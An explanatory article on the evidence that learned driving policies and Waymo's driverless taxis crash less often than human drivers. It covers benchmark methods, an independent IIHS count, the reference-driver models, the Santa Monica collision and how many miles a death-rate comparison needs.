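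Xiaomi's result is also good evidence that a planner can learn from cameras without copying human paths and match planners that do copy them. A second team, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusion in October 2026 in *TerraTransfer++*. They trained a teacher by self-play on 2.4 billion km of simulated driving, in traffic that a program placed at random, and passed its skills on to a camera planner. The planner scored 95.5 on navtest and 59.4 on navhard, slightly above DriveZero-Scale on both.

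There is much weaker evidence that planners learn better from RL policies than from human drivers. In Xiaomi's tests with the smaller network, the version that copied human paths scored 93.92 and the one that copied DriveRL's paths scored 93.61. The DriveRL version scored higher, at 94.41, only when the team also had DriveRL drive towards destinations that the recorded driver had not chosen. A recording contains one route through each scene, but a trained policy can demonstrate several, which is an advantage for training data even if the policy drives no better than a person on any one route.

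A planner that produces good four-second plans may still drive poorly over a whole route. Xiaomi tested DriveZero-Scale, without further training, on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real camera recordings. The planner completed 87.5% of the route on average in easy scenarios but only 34.6% in hard ones. Its score, which combines driving quality with distance completed, was 46.6 out of 100. This was the best result in Xiaomi's comparison, and Yin and colleagues later reached 54.1 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM has no human score, but a competent driver would probably finish most ordinary routes.

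Xiaomi has also run DriveRL in a small fleet of real cars. This version added self-play to its training and relied on the cars' own perception software instead of exact data. Xiaomi has published a video of the policy driving through dense city traffic, but no mileage or crash figures.

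## Do driverless cars on public roads crash less often than human drivers?

Unlike Xiaomi, Waymo publishes the mileage and crashes of its driverless cars, which it runs as taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both figures include crashes that someone else caused.

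### From rates to numbers of crashes

Waymo's human benchmark rate for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 1,023 of them in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles, or about 182. The same arithmetic for the other main outcomes gives:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
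| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |

The figure for serious crashes is the least certain because it relies on only three events. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. An earlier update from Waymo (2026), which covered 220 million miles to the end of March, also implies three serious crashes, so the next 51 million miles added none to the count.

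The reduction varies between cities:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three. The size of each city's reduction therefore depends mostly on the estimated human crash rate there.

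The type of crash matters even more. These are Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
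| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. A car that keeps its distance will rarely hit the vehicle in front, but it can do much less about a driver behind who fails to brake.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Crash data for driverless cars and human drivers come from different records. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes under a Standing General Order. Human crash rates are the number of police-recorded crashes in state databases divided by official estimates of miles driven.

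Until NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, so the federal reports include collisions that no ordinary driver would report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both the federal reports and records of human crashes capture more reliably.

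NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68 to compensate. The estimate is national and may not fit each city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

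The human crash rate must also be counted per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's record shows how often its own cars crash, so it should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average driver would look over 70% worse if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

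Waymo then adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive. If, for example, people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 2.4. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo does this calculation for small areas of each city.

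The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and it covers only passenger vehicles. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, since police databases would not list an untouched vehicle either. For example, if a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the benchmark does not count the crash.

Waymo's researchers published this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The current figures are based on the same method and cover almost five times as many miles.

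### An outside count of the same crashes

The most obvious objection is that Waymo wrote the analysis. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Bloomberg CityLab), Zipper (2026) quotes Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, as saying that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that outsiders can download its crash and location data and use them to reproduce its results. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, said in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* that Waymo had "been the best of the companies doing this".

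The objection weakened in July 2026, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded duplicates, incidents on private land, cases where a person was driving and events that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes across all operators.

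They then read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven 50 million miles. Those cars therefore had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo drove a different mix of cities from the human drivers, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the reduction to 67%.

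These judgements are subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports and found them in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police had some involvement in about 83 of them, more than the 64 the researchers counted. Using 83 would cut the reduction relative to human drivers to about 59%.

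The study isn't fully independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for that alone to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

### The San Francisco benchmark

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 3.4 times the one for Phoenix. The IIHS data can be used to check it, because they include human injury crashes for the whole urban area around each city, without Waymo's weighting. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes makes them roughly comparable with Waymo's benchmarks. All rates in the table are per million miles.

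| City | Human injury crashes (IIHS) | After correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The two sets of figures nearly agree for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is more than three times the IIHS-based figure. Much of the difference probably arises because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's weighting favours the dense streets where its taxis do most of their driving. This adjustment is sensible because people crash much more often per mile in downtown San Francisco than in the suburbs, but it makes the 90% reduction depend on accurate estimates of the human crash rate in small areas of one city. The reduction would be 64% with the IIHS-based benchmark,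 which assumes that Waymo's cars drive on average Bay Area streets.

Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. The San Francisco result is based on 25 Waymo crashes, where about 38 would be expected at the human rate, so chance could have changed it substantially in either direction. It also includes crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo (2025) warns in its data notes that Californian police records systematically miss many of these. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers crash about half as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but in Waymo's injury benchmarks they crash more than three times as often in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35%. For injury crashes, the IIHS figures put Waymo about 76% below human drivers in San Francisco,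 although this is based on five crashes.

### Night driving, slow streets and empty cars

Waymo does not adjust its comparison for time of day, because the official mileage data it uses for weighting are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the overnight share of its fleet's miles is about four times that of the average person. The missing adjustment probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. The IIHS crashes are consistent with this, as 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, against 27% of those involving human drivers.

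The effect of street speeds is less clear. Liu told Zipper that it was unfair to compare human drivers with cars that mostly use streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slow streets make injuries less likely in a collision, but they also have more pedestrians, parked cars and junctions per mile. Waymo's weighting matches the areas where people drive, but not their mix of fast and slow streets within each area.

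Waymo has an advantage in injury comparisons because its cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's cars in California cover about half their miles without a passenger. In the IIHS data, 25 of 31 police-reportable crashes of empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 18 of 33 when someone was on board.

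Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its stronger reply is that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a direct answer to Zipper, argues that Waymo's cars put people in danger roughly 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures.

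### What kinds of crash driverless cars have

Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which few operators publish, but researchers can study the mix of crash types without it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports from every operator of automated vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, though most results concern the 576 with no driver on board. A large language model assigned each report to a crash type in the federal scheme.

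Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of the human drivers'. The driverless cars' share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human drivers' share for crashes in which one car turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. The model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so its errors would tend to understate the single-vehicle difference. The result for turning crashes is less certain because Jang could not measure the model's accuracy on them.

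If driverless cars were hit from behind unusually often, every other type of crash would make up a smaller share of their total, even without becoming less common. But Waymo's rates per mile also show large reductions in the same types, including 97% for single-vehicle injury crashes, so the two methods support each other.

Jang also examined who hit whom in rear-end crashes that involved a significant injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Across all human rear-end crashes there is one striking car for every struck car, a ratio of 1. Driverless cars had a ratio of 0.121, which means they struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck. Comparing these ratios assumes that being struck mainly reflects how much a car is on the road. If driverless cars get hit because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang found little sign of this, because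 driverless cars that were hit from behind were stationary slightly less often than human-driven cars that were hit from behind.

Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in crash rates per mile. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit the car in front twice in 50 million miles, 91% below the human rate, while other cars hit them from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate. The second reduction isn't statistically clear, so there is little evidence on whether Waymo's cars get hit from behind less often than human-driven cars. The study also found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three such crashes.

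Among crashes above the same severity threshold in Jang's data, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human crashes. The driverless share rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity. These figures don't measure how often the cars crashed.

### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

No comparable record exists for any other American operator. NHTSA makes companies report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that without mileage it is impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes with its automation in control, including those with a supervisor on board, while Cruise had 50, Zoox 10 and the remaining companies 10 between them, but a low count could reflect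 either careful driving or few miles.

Tesla and Zoox have run driverless taxis in far fewer places than Waymo. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data on either service to draw conclusions, and neither company answered Zipper's questions. We can infer little about their safety from Waymo's record, because they use different cars and software.

One company's safety record can't be assumed to apply to another, as Cruise shows. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, an early comparison, used mileage that both companies had reported to a Californian regulator, but this came to only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its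 path, then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require every operator to disclose its mileage. Waymo told Axios that it supports the institute's call for better reporting.

### A system on the road, not a policy

Waymo's crash record depends on much more than its driving policy. The cars have sensors that can watch all sides at once, and they drive only in areas that Waymo has chosen and prepared. Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit, and they don't get drunk or tired. Researchers can't tell from Waymo's data how much each of these factors contributes. For example, the near-absence of single-vehicle crashes might come mostly from constant attention and moderate speed, which a car could achieve with hand-written rules.

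People also help the cars. Waymo says its remote staff give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry practice. Zipper describes such staff as occasionally taking the controls. The federal reports don't show how often this happens across the industry, because they put remote driving and remote advice in one category. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't claim its cars are safe without disclosing how much human help they get. Remote advice could hardly prevent a collision that develops in a second or two, but it may help a car avoid danger in a confusing situation. It also has limits, as when many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

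The software changes too, so the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Koopman thinks companies should restart the count after each major update, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Waymo says it tests every major update before release and that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Comparing its successive reports suggests that between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its cars had roughly 30 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 160. That is again a reduction of about 80%, so its injury crash record does not seem to have worsened recently.

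Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that a driverless system can have fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same city streets. But the data cover the driving system as a whole and don't show how much of the driving is learned or what part, if any, reinforcement learning plays. Neither Waymo's method nor the IIHS study attributes any of the reduction in crashes to a learned component. The record is therefore not a test of policies like Gigaflow's or DriveRL, which were trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. Testing such a policy on the road would mean running it and a non-learned alternative in the same cars, on the same streets, with the same remote staff.

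## Which human driver is the right yardstick, and how many miles does a comparison need?

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to everyone who drives a passenger car in the same areas. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Beating it means streets get safer when a Waymo car replaces a typical driver, which is what a city needs to know before it allows driverless taxis. But a sober person deciding whether to take the taxi or drive home needs a comparison with a careful driver.

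The crash rate of careful drivers is unknown. Police reports may show that a driver in a crash was drunk, but Waymo points out that calculating a rate also requires the number of miles that drunk and sober people drive, which is difficult to estimate. Distraction is even harder to measure, because the same person can be attentive one minute and distracted the next. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites a 2019 study of recorded everyday driving in which people who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. Subtracting the phone-related crashes would therefore make the remaining drivers look safer than they are.

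Waymo's lead over the average driver is large enough to limit how much the choice of yardstick can change the result. Its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes, which is hard because careless drivers also hit them.

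### Newer cars as the yardstick

A benchmark can account for old cars more easily than for careless drivers. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims (demands for compensation from other people after a crash). One benchmark covered all human-driven cars in the same regions, and another covered only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features.

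Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The published reductions imply the following numbers of claims for human drivers over the same distance:

| Claims | Waymo | All human-driven cars | Newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
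| Property damage | 9 | About 75 (Waymo 88% lower) | About 64 (Waymo 86% lower) |
| Injury | 2 | About 25 (Waymo 92% lower) | About 20 (Waymo 90% lower) |

Drivers of newer cars had somewhat fewer claims, but most of the gap to Waymo remained, so vehicle age explains little of it. The reduction in injury claims is uncertain because Waymo had only two. That count is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7.2 claims over the same mileage, so the reduction relative to newer cars could be between 64% and 99%.

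Liability claims, unlike crash counts, mostly reflect crashes in which the insured car may have been to blame. A driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a light, for example, usually makes a claim rather than facing one. The benchmark based on newer cars accounts for improvements in vehicles, but its drivers still include drunk and distracted people.

### How NIEON predicts an attentive driver's reaction

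Waymo's other approach is to put its software and NIEON, its model of a sober, attentive driver, in the same simulated emergency and compare the outcomes.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that a driver's reaction time depends on what the driver expected. Someone approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake, so its brake lights call for no sudden response, whereas the same lights on an open motorway are a surprise. A simpler model would give every driver the same reaction time, such as the 1.25 seconds for brake lights that an influential paper proposed in 2000.

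The model therefore starts its clock at the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectation. It then measures how long the evidence takes to become unmistakable, which Engström and colleagues call the ramp-up time. For a braking car ahead, the ramp-up ends when the car's image in the driver's eye is widening by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, per second. The predicted reaction time, in seconds, is:

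reaction time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger becomes clear in 0.2 seconds, the model reacts after 0.72 seconds. If the danger takes two seconds to become clear, it reacts after 1.57 seconds. A fixed reaction time of 1.25 seconds would be too slow in the first case and too fast in the second.

Engström and colleagues fitted this line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes recorded in the cars of ordinary American drivers, excluding drivers who had looked away or were impaired. The correlation between ramp-up time and reaction time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in these drivers' reaction times.

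They also checked the formula against four simulator experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. The model reacted faster than the average participant in three of the four. In the experiment with the slowest reactions, it predicted 2.36 seconds and participants took 3.16 on average. This makes NIEON a fairly strict benchmark for rear-end conflicts, although the experiments tested only average times. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of this kind, cautions that Waymo's researchers fitted a more automated version, which accumulates surprise continuously, only to reaction times generated by their own simpler formula.

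Once it reacts, the NIEON model brakes or swerves as hard as people did in recorded near-crashes. It reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 metres per second squared in under 0.3 seconds. Scanlon and colleagues replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with either Waymo's software or NIEON in place of one of the drivers. In the 16 cases where another road user's action forced an emergency manoeuvre, Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Across all 16, Waymo's software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, but the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case.

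Whether a system beats NIEON also depends on how strict Waymo makes the model. Kusano and colleagues explain that changing the constant in the formula, 0.63 for rear-end conflicts, is similar to choosing a part of the human population that reacts faster or slower. Waymo sets a faster reaction for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to cause severe injuries.

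A more basic limitation is that NIEON takes over only when the emergency begins. Until then, the simulated human has the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so if the car drives too fast toward a parked van that might hide a child, the simulated human does too. Scanlon and colleagues designed the test this way to isolate emergency reactions from what they call conflict avoidance, such as slowing down near the van.

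### The competent and careful driver

The "competent and careful human driver" in the draft UN rules would presumably slow down near the van, but engineers have to define that driver in numbers before they can test a car against it. The UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping on motorways did this with a fixed reaction time. Scanlon and colleagues object that people respond faster in more urgent situations, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time.

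Evidence from real drivers supports the objection. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) combines simulator experiments with recordings of everyday driving, and finds that people facing an oncoming car in their lane notice it, wait, and then respond. Waiting is reasonable if the other driver is likely to move back. A model with a fixed reaction time would swerve or brake while a competent person was still working out what was happening. People also have to choose what to do, but earlier experiments concentrated on when they react. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a simulator study, *Looking for an out*, of how drivers choose and carry out an evasive manoeuvre.

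Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, use one model for both the timing and the choice of a driver's evasive maneuver. Their simulated driver keeps updating its estimate of what other road users will do, and brakes, swerves or does both as the situation develops. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for "Reference Driver", and announced its publication in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

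ReD can also anticipate a risk and act before an emergency begins, which NIEON cannot do. That makes it a much better candidate for the UN's careful driver. ReD still needs testing by people outside Waymo, where four of its seven creators work. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. The announcement includes no results comparing Waymo's cars with ReD.

### The collision in Santa Monica

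A collision near a school in California shows how much the choice between these model drivers matters. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica. It had turned into a side street and was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl crossed quickly in front of it from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the American transport accident investigator.

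Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company, its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

A small difference in timing could explain those two speeds. The distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. At NIEON's maximum braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.0 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.1 metres. If both braked equally hard, Waymo's car started braking about 1.9 metres earlier, which is a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

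A model human who reacted a quarter of a second sooner would have done as well as the car, and one who reacted half a second later would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. A quarter of a second is small compared with the uncertainty in the model. Engström and colleagues had two people mark the start and end of the surprise in each video, and the two settled a disagreement by discussion only if it reached 0.3 seconds. Waymo's statement gives the three speeds but not when the model's clock started or how strict a version of the model it used. Missy Cummings, the robotics researcher, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should share its video, including what the girl was doing before she came into view.

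Even a perfect estimate would compare only reactions. Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman objects that Waymo's model leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a child appearing from between vehicles during school drop-off is predictable. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, which suggests that quick reactions are not the main part of safe driving.

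By the same arithmetic, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped in time, because stopping from 15 mph takes 225 units of distance and Waymo's car covered 253 before it hit the girl. A modeled human driver who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car would also have stopped in time if they had approached at about 12 mph, 5 mph slower than the car did.

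It is unclear whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. Waymo's car was well below the 25 mph speed limit, and many ordinary drivers would probably have been going faster and hit the girl harder. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which the car would cover in 1.6 seconds. In the investigator's account, the girl got out of the last car in a queue at a stop sign, while NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Double-parked cars outside a school are a much stronger warning than a queue that children may be getting out. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), but a careful driver allows for children doing this.

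NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution near the school. That is closer to the UN's standard than to NIEON's.

### How many miles without a death

Researchers have to count deaths to find out how often a fleet kills people, because judging individual crashes against a model driver cannot show this. Deaths are very rare per mile, even among human drivers. According to Axios, nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so the rate is roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles.

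Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death. If its true death rate per mile were *r*, the expected number of deaths would be *rN*. For rare, independent events, the probability of seeing none is *e*^(−*rN*). To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below the human one, we need the probability of a clean record at the human rate to be no more than 5%:

*e*^(−*rN*) ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

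Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A rate of 1.25 gives 240 million.

Any death raises the requirement, because a fleet with some deaths needs more miles to show that its rate is still below the human one:

| Deaths recorded | Miles needed at 1.25 deaths per 100 million |
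|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 504 million |
| 3 | 620 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now close to the minimum needed to compare death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths over that distance, and the chance of no deaths is 3.4%. At the 2016 rate that chance is 5.2%, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly pass or fail a test at the 5% level, depending on which year's rate we use.

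Waymo says it publishes no separate count of deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Any of its three crashes with a serious injury or death may have been fatal. If one was, Waymo would need about 380 million miles for the result to be significant.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It covers motorways, rural roads and trucks, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets at modest speeds, where human drivers probably kill fewer people per mile. If the human rate there were half the national one, the number of miles needed with a clean record would double to 480 million. Counting by vehicle, as Waymo does for other crashes, would reduce the number of miles needed.

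Meeting these thresholds shows only that a fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate, not by how much. Smaller differences take more miles to detect. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need more than 11 billion miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the same confidence level, that it was safer. With a rate 80% lower, it would need about 500 million. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 500 million in the second half of 2027. Comparing death rates will therefore soon be practical for the largest fleet, but not for its smaller competitors.

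Waymo has driven enough miles so far to compare severe crashes, a broader category than fatal ones. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over those miles, and Waymo had three. To conclude that Waymo also prevents deaths, we have to assume that its severe crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' are. This seems likely, since Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit and they cannot drive drunk. But a rare software fault could kill people in ways that human drivers seldom do, and three severe crashes are far too few to rule this out.

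### When the driver changes with every update

All these calculations treat the fleet as one driver, but Waymo regularly replaces its software. Jang argues that each release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers, whereas the population of human drivers changes only gradually. Combining miles from many versions gives their average safety, and the version now on the road may be safer or less safe than that average.

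If Waymo released a major update every three months, each version would drive about 51 million miles at the current pace. A fleet with the national human death rate would average 0.64 deaths over that distance and have a 53% chance of none, so we would learn almost nothing from one version having no deaths. Severe crashes are more informative, since human drivers would have about 11 in 51 million miles. Waymo has so far added no severe crashes to its count for the second quarter of 2026.

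Waymo defends pooling by arguing that researchers already do it for other safety technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine systems from several manufacturers. It also says that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown so quickly. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but it gives less assurance about the next release.

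Jang instead uses a statistical model in which data from one city or software version partly informs the estimate for another. For each of four cities, the model gave the city's own crash record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46 and drew the rest of the estimate from the average. Even a large American city had too little data to rely on by itself, and splitting its record by software version would leave less data for each estimate.

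Some failures don't appear in crash rates. Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so a comparison of crashes per mile would have missed the problem. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars may be ten times worse than people around school buses, though he doesn't show the calculation.

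Waymo can compare a new software version with NIEON in simulated emergencies before release, but it can gather road miles with that version only afterwards. Kusano and colleagues require the software to do at least as well as NIEON within each group of situations, such as vehicles cutting across its path, so that good results in one group cannot hide poor results in another. But they do not weight the situations by how often they occur on the road, so the tests cannot produce a crash rate. And because NIEON copies how the car approaches each emergency, a new version that drove too fast past a school could still pass.

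## Why might skill on a track or in a simulator not carry over to the road?

Racing policies learn to control a car at the limit of handling, a skill that matters in few road crashes. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph, far below that limit. Better car control would hardly have helped, but a slower approach might have prevented the collision.

### What people get wrong when they crash

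In the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, American federal investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and recorded the last failure before each one, which was the driver's in 94% of cases. Of these driver failures, 41% were failures to notice something, often because the driver was distracted or had not looked properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as taking a bend too fast or misjudging a gap, and 7% mostly involved drivers falling asleep. Only 11% were errors of control, such as overcorrecting in a skid.

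The survey was done before smartphones were common, and it names only the last failure before a crash, which hides earlier ones. A driver who skids may have been looking away a second before. According to federal records, 40,901 people died on American roads in 2023, about 30% of them in crashes involving a drunk driver, 29% in crashes involving speeding and 8% in crashes involving distraction. These groups overlap, and the figure for distraction is probably too low, because police often can't establish that a driver was distracted.

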